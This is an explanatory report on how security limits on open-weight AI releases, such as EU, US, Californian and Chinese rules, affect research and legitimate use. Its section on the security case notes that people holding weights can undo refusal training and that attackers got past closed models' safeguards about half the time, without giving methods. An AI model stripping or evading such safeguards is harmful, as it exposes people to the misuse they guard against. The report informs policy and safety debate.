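# How security limits on open-weight AI releases affect legitimate use and research

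## What is an open-weight model, and why limit its release?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. When someone types a question into a chatbot, software turns the words into numbers, uses the weights to perform a very long series of calculations on them, and turns the result back into words. The weights therefore contain most of what the developer paid for, and anyone with a copy can use the model without paying to develop it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

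Meta has released its Llama models with open weights, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (with Qwen), Moonshot (with Kimi) and Z.ai (with GLM) have done the same with theirs. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights to itself. Users reach the model through a website or an API, a programming interface that takes a user's input and returns the model's output.

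Governments and developers limit open-weight releases, or propose to, mainly because nobody can take a published model back. Some limits forbid publication, while others allow it but require a test, registration or a delay, or impose liability. The limits are meant to prevent misuse, but university research, small firms' products, outside safety testing and network defence use the same files. Deciding whether a limit is worthwhile requires, among other things, some estimate of how much it hinders this work.

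### What a holder of the weights can do

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can feed it patient notes without sending them to another company. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. Bengio and colleagues give medical note-taking, legal drafting and minority languages as examples. Fine-tuning can take hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) with methods that adjust only a small part of the model, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* (2026).

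An API returns a model's answer. Someone with the weights can also read the numbers the model computes while producing it, alter some of them, and see how the output changes. Some safety research needs this access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that this includes some of its own work.

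A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas a provider can change or retire a model behind an API at any time. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, as AI Central noted, applications that relied on them had to migrate or break. Retiring a model also prevents researchers from repeating experiments that used it, because outsiders can no longer access it.

These differences are less clear-cut in practice. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through an API, and Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example, though the customer trains on OpenAI's terms and never receives the weights. Having the weights is also of limited use to someone who cannot run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the software foundation Mozilla, which advocates open models, lists a configuration of 64 or more specialised chips to serve it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's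 open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* (2026). On the capability index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. Many people therefore use open-weight models through someone else's servers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hosted models, Mozilla counted open weights in eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026. These users give up some of the privacy but can still move to another host.

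Open source, in the strict sense, requires more than open weights. The release must also include the code, enough information about the training data, and a licence that places few conditions on use. Meta's Llama models fail to meet several of these requirements, since their licence restricts use and Meta did not release the training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Someone who has the weights can therefore usually study what a model does in great detail but may still be unable to trace what it learned from or rebuild it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that training data helps to explain a model's outputs, while replication takes nearly every component. Limits on releasing weights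 mostly affect work that needs only the weights.

### The security case for limits

The argument for limits is that a developer has much less control over a model after publishing its weights. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix a weak safeguard, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual abusers, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot be sure that users will install it.

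Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and people with the weights can undo that training. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on offensive computer security tasks in 2026, the models' safeguards barely interfered. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported that a search on the hosting site Hugging Face for versions with the refusals removed returned more than 8,000 models. Most of these are presumably used harmlessly, but some harm is well documented. In an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

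Better safeguards may narrow the problem. One promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite work in which filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But filtering can also remove knowledge that legitimate users want. Overall, Bengio and colleagues consider the real-world strength of such defences unproven.

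Closed models also carry security risks. In figures that Bengio and colleagues collected in 2025, attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. In joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that a system's risk depends on its use and surrounding controls as well as its openness. That seems right for a company deploying a model in good faith, but it does less to answer the security case for limiting release, which concerns people who will not add any controls.

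### Marginal risk, and why it does not end the argument

Most of the information a criminal could get from a dangerous model is available elsewhere, so it helps to consider a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a new open-weight model is no more useful to a fraudster than last year's was, its marginal risk for fraud is close to zero, regardless of how much fraud there is.

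This principle is hard to object to, but people who accept it still reach opposite conclusions about the same release, partly because they choose different baselines. Suppose a new open-weight model matches a closed model that has been on sale for six months. The release adds little compared with everything on the market. But if the baseline includes only models that an attacker can run unwatched, the new model may be the first with its level of capability, and then the whole jump in capability counts as new.

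The baseline also shifts as more models are released. Bengio and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases in risk can compound. In a hypothetical case, a regulator approves any release that raises the yearly chance of some disaster by no more than 0.1 percentage points above the existing level. After twenty approved releases, the yearly chance could be up to two percentage points higher, though no single approval was the mistake. A defender of the test can reply that the alternative, blaming the twentieth developer for the first nineteen releases, is unfair and would not reduce the risk already present.

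Evaluators also have to estimate what a model could do after strangers modify it, and they have to do this before release, while the decision can still change. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss open-weight models, published in August 2025, by fine-tuning them for harmful ends itself. It reported that the modified models stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Such a test is about the best evidence a developer can offer before release, but it only shows what the developer's own team managed to do.

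CSET observed that when the evidence is uncertain, people emphasize the benefits or risks that bear on what they already care about most, such as research, national security or the concentration of power in industry. In July 2026, for example, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter that conceded "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days that he thought the opposite effect on safeguards was at least as likely. Both sides had products to sell, and neither based its claim on a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

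### How far open models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the strongest open-weight model available, found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better, and averaged the gaps between the two dates. The average rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the earlier leader rather than match it within statistical error.

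The models improved a lot in those four months. The average capability gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap looks somewhat larger for computer security. AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI gives the network result less weight because it is based on fewer tests, and it cautions against applying either figure to other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, gives an estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months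 behind on cyber tasks.

The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which uses some private tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The newsletter Interconnects attributes much of the disagreement between CAISI and Epoch to their choice of benchmarks, and adds that both test models in simpler set-ups than the coding tools developers use.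 A range of four to eight months covers these estimates, and the evidence doesn't justify a narrower one.

Supporters of limits see the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have those months to find and repair weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards, and a smaller gap gives them less time. For opponents, a small gap means that a limit would deprive lawful users of something close to the best models that exist. It also supports their argument on marginal risk, provided that closed models belong in the baseline. A large gap would weaken both of the opponents' points, but it would leave people who need weights further behind everyone else, and a limit that kept them on today's models would put them further behind with every closed release.

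### What counts as an effect of a limit

The effect of a limit is the difference between what users do under it, including any switch to substitutes, and what they would have done without it. A substitute is another model or form of access that does the same job well enough for a given user. Legitimate use here means lawful use that the limit was not meant to stop.

Accounting for substitution can greatly change the estimated effect of a release limit. For example, a laboratory might plan ten experiments on a new open-weight model, only for a rule to delay its release. It might then run five on an older open-weight model and two through an API, and drop three. The effect is three lost experiments, plus any loss of quality, time or money in the other seven. Counting all ten as lost would ignore the laboratory's substitutions.

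A blocked model may have a close substitute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, from January, scores 148.2, and their error ranges overlap widely. If a rule had blocked only K2.6, most users would have used K2.5 or a rival model instead and might have struggled to notice the difference. Blocking every new open-weight release would have a larger effect, because the substitutes would stop improving too. Even an excellent API may not be a substitute for people who need to examine a model's internals.

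Few studies of AI measure an effect in this sense, which would require comparing similar users with and without a limit, or the same users before and after one. Most show how many papers, products or security tools depend on open weights, and the reader has to infer the loss from a limit. Counting every dependent project as lost overstates the damage, since some would have gone ahead by other means. But a count of existing projects also misses those that nobody started because the weights were unavailable.

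## Which limits on release exist or have been proposed?

None of the United States, the European Union and China bans open-weight models as a class. Current rules set conditions on release, mostly paperwork and testing. Since October 2026, China has also required companies to register some exports of AI technology. Governments have so far either only proposed stricter limits or dropped them before enforcing them.

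Many of these rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. It is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the model. The table lists the limits from lightest to heaviest.

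| Limit | Who must act | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting (California, SB 53) | Developer | More than 10^26 FLOP; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| Documentation (EU AI Act) | Developer | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; open-source models escape part of this | In force since August 2025 |
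| Testing and risk reduction (EU AI Act) | Developer | "Systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | In force since August 2025 |
| Mandatory testing before release (Anthropic's proposal) | Developer | "Sufficiently capable" models; no threshold given | Proposal |
| Registration (China, Announcement 48) | Exporter | Transferring a listed technology abroad | In force since October 16, 2026 |
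| Export licence (US, AI Diffusion Rule) | Exporter | Unpublished weights of models at or above 10^26 FLOP | Never enforced; formally removed in November 2026 |
| Export licence (China, Announcement 48) | Exporter | 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking, among other entries | Proposal |
| Liability for hosts (US) | Companies that host Chinese models | Unsettled | Discussed in summer 2026; apparently not adopted |
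| Ban on business use (US) | US companies | Using a Chinese open-weight model | Reportedly considered in July 2026; apparently not adopted |
| Export ban (China, Announcement 48) | Exporter | Tools that generate malicious code and models trained on "core data", among other entries | Proposal |

### Monitoring and reporting in the United States

A government can monitor open-weight models without restricting their release. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended roughly this in July 2024, in a report that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had requested. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on risks and benefits, evaluate it against agreed warning signs, and keep the ability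 to act later.

Monitoring places very little burden on developers. Its weakness is that warning signs found in a published model come too late, so officials have to look for them in closed models. Because open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, officials would have to gather evidence, reach a decision and put a rule in place faster than regulators usually do.

Biden's order also required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that California used the same threshold in SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models. Since January 2026, developers above the threshold have had to publish a report on each new model when they release it and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million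 in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

SB 53 applies to both open-weight and closed models. A developer must disclose its tests and follow its own published framework, but it does not need government permission to release the weights.

### What open models escape in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Their developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not the last two. Those based outside the EU are also exempt from having to appoint a representative there.

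To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict it above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence probably fails this test because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission.

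A model loses the exemption from documentation if the Act classes it as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though a developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The developer must then provide the full documentation and notify the Commission. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

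Some open-weight developers have probably reached the EU's threshold. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models trained with the most computation used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the one in California's SB 53. A developer could therefore publish one of these models with no duties under SB 53 but have to run the full set of safety tests the EU requires.

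These duties don't suit published weights well, because reporting an incident does little good if the developer can't change the copies already in use. Most of the useful work must therefore happen before release.

The rules are much lighter for people who adapt someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream developer takes on a model provider's duties only if its modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation, and the duties then cover only the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a high-end GPU sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second more than 500 years.

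These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The American licence that exempted published weights

A licence requirement is stricter than a reporting or testing requirement, because officials can refuse the licence. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also introduced a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

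Published weights were exempt, as published information generally is under US export law. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in another country, but it could have published the same weights without one. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a licence would have protected little that the public didn't already have.

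The government never enforced the requirement. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and suspending enforcement, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Some accounts therefore date the end of the rule to 2025. The control on weights was removed from the regulations on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

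The replacement rule requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from using rented computers to get around existing chip restrictions. The rule may also affect the supply of open weights, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models and it could leave them with less computing power to train the next ones.

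### China's Announcement 48

China has gone further than the United States towards licensing open-weight releases. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibited AI entries and 17 restricted ones in its analysis, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

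The proposed prohibitions cover AI tools that generate malicious code and change it to evade detection, if the tools meet set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) for use in the same sensitive settings. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's analysis, also lists the restricted entries, which range from chip design to the translation of ethnic minority languages. One entry covers AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers use.

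For open weights, the important entry covers the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
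- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat training on "important data" as a separate entry from size and ranking, so a model could need a licence because of its size alone. Some press reports made the size and ranking entry look narrower. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, described restrictions on models that were trained on important data and also had two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. A model is exempt from the data entry if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met several safety conditions, or if the data was lawfully public. The size and ranking tests still apply to an exempt model.

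The two numerical thresholds catch quite different models. ChinaTalk reports that, as of October 20, 2026, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates, while four had passed two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The difference comes largely from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each piece of text. A common approximation puts training computation at six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The last of those four names indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are in use at a time. If Alibaba trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the computation would be:

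6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the compute threshold. To reach it, Alibaba would need to train a model of the same size on about 175 trillion tokens. The parameter threshold is therefore the main constraint for now. ChinaTalk points out that developers could easily avoid it by keeping their models just under two trillion parameters.

The ranking condition is harder to predict. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any. The possible measures include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. ChinaTalk reads the condition as covering any model in the top ten on any one of these measures. A fairly small model could then be covered because it was popular or efficient to train. Rankings also differ from one another and change from week to week,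 so a developer may not know during training whether it will need a licence at release.

The controls don't cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication, so a laboratory abroad that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. But a new model isn't public until someone publishes it, so the first release of a restricted model would still count as an export. The ministry promises automatic licensing for that step. A spokesperson told Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that exports could proceed upon registration under this system. The promise covers only restricted technologies, and Akin's account describes no such route for prohibited ones.

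If automatic licensing works as the ministry describes, an open-weight developer would only have to file a form and perhaps wait a short time. The ministry hasn't published all the details, though, and licensing would give officials a chance to ask questions or delay a release. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised exceptions as already in force.

The draft is strictest about private transfers of weights. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app without an export licence. A Chinese company would need a licence to install the same model on a foreign customer's own machines, but installing it on the company's own cloud abroad could qualify for automatic licensing. A foreign hospital that wanted a customised, unpublished model on its premises would therefore face a restriction, which it could avoid by sending its data to the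 provider or using a public model.

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately on October 16. Companies must register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports already under way, and must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The announcement doesn't list open-weight release as one of these cases. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a field for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases. It also notes that companies must judge for themselves what to report.

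The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), relayed an October 22 state-media post saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. This shows that registration can be quick, since it took at most six days in these cases. However, state media have an interest in reassuring people, and both companies are prominent enough to expect quick treatment.

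The public consultation closed on November 15. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the plan as routine regulation and reported no outcome. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the rules as proposals on December 3, though its wording suggests that the firm wrote it before the consultation ended. China appears not to have adopted the revised catalogue by early December, leaving only registration in force.

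How far this is a security limit is debatable. The ministry justifies the AI entries by saying that hostile groups could use such technology against critical systems, and that reasoning fits the malicious-code entry well. ChinaTalk describes the controls on leading models as primarily a way to protect Chinese intellectual property. An automatic licence for anyone who publishes a model worldwide would do little to keep attackers from getting the model.

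### Proposals for liability and bans in the United States

In summer 2026, the American debate was about whether to stop people in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. The options included the Entity List, financial sanctions and liability for US companies that host the models. Reports in July also suggested that some officials were considering banning US businesses from using the models.

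The US Entity List restricts what American companies may export to a listed organisation, such as chips or software, but doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading what that organisation publishes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the list in January 2025, and Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's products were available on US cloud services, including Amazon's. Financial sanctions could go much further, since they can prohibit Americans from doing any business with a company. Their effect on someone who already has a free copy of a model and never deals with its developer is less clear.

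Making hosts liable would leave publication legal but put pressure on the companies that make models easy to obtain. A site that stores model files, or a cloud company that runs them for customers, could face legal claims over models it didn't make. The effect would depend on details not settled in the debate, such as whether a host would be liable for every harm or only after ignoring a warning.

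California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required some developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and the state could have sued those who didn't. It applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. They would also have been responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million. This was the contentious part for open-weight models, because the original developer can't supervise the people who fine-tune them.

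As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have banned business use or adopted a liability rule for hosts. Bloomberg still described US sanctions on the Chinese AI industry as a possibility when it reported on Announcement 48 in October.

### Developers who keep the weights back

Developers can withhold a model's weights without any law requiring it. Meta had released the weights of its earlier Llama models, but it did not release those of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in July 2025 that "superintelligence" would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Safety is a plausible reason for keeping a model closed, but so is commercial advantage, since a company that keeps its best model closed can charge for access and make it harder for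 rivals to copy. Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights in August 2026, so it seems to be deciding model by model rather than giving up on open release.

Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026). For a researcher who needs the weights, this has the same effect as a legal ban on releasing them, except that the company can reverse its decision and no court or regulator has to hear the researcher's objection.

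### What Anthropic and the industry letter want

The industry letter of July 24, 2026, and Dario Amodei's reply to it set out the main positions in the American debate. Microsoft's hosted copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories. They urge policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", give researchers and new companies more access to computing power, and fund shared datasets and testing tools. They want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" rather than on an assumption that closed models are safer.

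Amodei answered in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that a ban on business use would miss those most likely to do harm, who are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He was more worried that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, whether or not they published the weights. He therefore called for tighter controls on chips and for action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

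To address misuse, Amodei proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risks are dangers from a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Less capable models, including those from universities and new companies, would be exempt. He added that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

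Both sides therefore oppose a general ban, and they disagree mostly about when evidence of harm is needed. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable if governments can still respond after a release, but that is hard once the weights are published. Testing before release avoids that problem, but Amodei didn't say what the capability threshold should be, who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. If a model that failed couldn't be released, passing the test would amount to getting a licence. An open-weight model might also fail where a closed one passed, because a closed model's developer can count monitoring and account bans among its safeguards.

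Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open-weight models. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic too, but would probably add less to its costs than to a newcomer's because it already tests extensively. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim. He opposes the ban, which counts against the simplest version of that accusation.

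The signatories' interests are more varied. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the servers. Hugging Face and Together AI distribute or run open models, so liability for hosts would fall on companies like them. Meta, Mistral and Reflection develop open models. Uber, Spotify and DoorDash are potential customers who gain from lower prices and a choice of suppliers. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in companies that build on other people's models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The non-profit signatories, such as EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, have less to gain from sales, but open development is their purpose.

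OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, although both earn money from closed models that open weights undercut. Their signatures are somewhat better evidence of conviction than a chip seller's, but signing required little of them because the letter doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything.

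## What research cannot be done without the weights?

Many projects need only a closed model's answers, which researchers can study through an API. Limits on open weights matter most to researchers who need to change a model, look inside it or choose the machine it runs on. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, CSET, 2025) catalogues this kind of work, based on several hundred papers.

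### How the CSET study worked

The CSET team chose eight families of open-weight language models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024). For each family, they searched for papers that named the model in the title or abstract and reviewed the most cited, up to 100 per family. This gave them about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024. They kept a paper only if they could quote a passage showing that the researchers had used the model in a way that required its weights. That left 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates.

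For comparison, the CSET team reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that used one. In 129 of these, the researchers only prompted the model, which was GPT-4 or Claude 3. The other eight, which the team had to search for separately, fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API.

The 258 papers don't show what proportion of AI research needs weights. Many of the papers the team rejected only mentioned a model, and others only prompted one.

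### Eight ways to use a model

Miller and colleagues sorted what researchers did into eight uses. Five need the weights, two mostly need them, and one, prompting, does not. The shares below add up to more than 100% because many papers combined several uses.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly |
| Examining internals | 27% | Slightly |
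| Compression | 27% | No |
| Modification | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | No |
| Combination | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

Most researchers who fine-tuned a model trained it on new material, such as Chinese vocabulary or worked mathematics problems. Others tested new training methods. In 2021 a Stanford team used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, an efficient way to adapt a model without updating most of its weights. Other researchers have since cited their paper more than 4,000 times.

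OpenAI's fine-tuning service in June 2025 would have suited researchers with new training data better than those with new training methods. Customers could choose among eight models and three training methods, upload 512 megabytes of data, and adjust three settings. They could watch the model's error rate fall during training but couldn't see what had changed inside it. That is enough for some experiments. One team fine-tuned GPT-3 and the open-weight Llama 1 on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that neither model could then infer that B is A. The team needed only 3,600 examples, and the GPT-3 half of the experiment did not require open weights.

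In continued pretraining, researchers train an existing model further on a large body of ordinary text and update most or all of its weights, whereas fine-tuning usually involves a smaller, labelled dataset. One group continued pretraining Llama 2 on medical articles and clinical guidelines, so they did not have to build a medical model from scratch. The boundary between the two methods is vague, and the CSET team mostly followed the terms that the researchers used.

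Examining a model's internals means reading its weights or the numbers it computes while it works. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), for example, traced how information moved through a GPT model as it used examples in its prompt to do a task. Given a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model can often label the next one correctly without further training. In the early layers, the label words collected information from the examples, and in the later layers the model drew on those words to make its prediction.

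At most, an API shows the probabilities of the words the model might have chosen, and providers can withdraw even those. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) used two versions of GPT-4.1 because it was the last OpenAI series whose word probabilities were available through the API.

Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. Researchers can store each weight less precisely, delete weights that contribute little, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's internal calculations. NVIDIA researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion and a Llama model from 8 billion to 4 billion, and found that the compressed Mistral model beat others of its size on common tests. Only three papers benchmarked models on hardware, which researchers often do after compression to learn how well the smaller model runs on a phone.

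Combination joins models. A team at Cairo University attached a language model to one trained on chest X-rays to draft radiology reports. Modification covers any other change to a model's internal workings. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2 to develop a faster version of attention, the calculation that relates each word in a text to the others. At least seven other papers in the CSET sample used their method, so losing that project would have slowed several more.

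### Where an API would have stopped two experiments

Chemists often write molecules as strings of characters in SMILES notation, where ethanol is CCO. General-purpose language models were bad at this notation in 2024. *LlaSMol* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned four open-weight models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 3.3 million question-and-answer pairs that the team had collected across 14 chemistry tasks. The fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, about 42 million in the Mistral version, or 0.58% of the model. The paper compared the fine-tuned models with specialised chemistry models and with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which the team only prompted. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on three of the tasks.

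| Task | Fine-tuned Mistral | Best of the other three fine-tuned models | Better of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a chemical name into SMILES | 70.1% | 58.7% | 17.7% | 73.5% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 63.3% | 53.1% | 3.7% | 78.7% |
| Find starting materials for a product | 32.9% | 25.7% | 1.1% | 47.0% |

Yu and colleagues could have prepared their data with only API access, and in fact used GPT-4 to reword their questions. The first problem would have been uploading the data. The 512-megabyte limit allows about 155 characters for each of the 3.3 million pairs, and each pair has to include a question, a molecule and an answer written as a sentence. OpenAI's earlier limit of one gigabyte might have been enough, though, and customers can ask for more.

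The training itself would have been a bigger obstacle. Yu and colleagues chose which parts of each model to train and found that training more of them improved the results substantially. OpenAI's service doesn't offer that choice, and it wouldn't have let them publish the finished model for other chemists to download. They might still have made a useful chemistry model with a closed service, but without the findings about method, and no one else could have built on it.

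The chemistry results also give rare direct evidence of how well other models could replace an open-weight one. If Mistral's model had never been released, the team would have used one of the other three and scored between 7 and 11 percentage points lower on these tasks. With no open-weight model, and only prompting available, they would have scored between 32 and 60 points lower. Fine-tuning a closed model would presumably have recovered some of that. A chemist who only wanted the right answer would have lost nothing, because the specialised models did better on all three tasks. The choice of tasks also somewhat favours the fine-tuned model, since Claude 3 Opus was slightly better at a few others, including predicting how well a substance dissolves in water.

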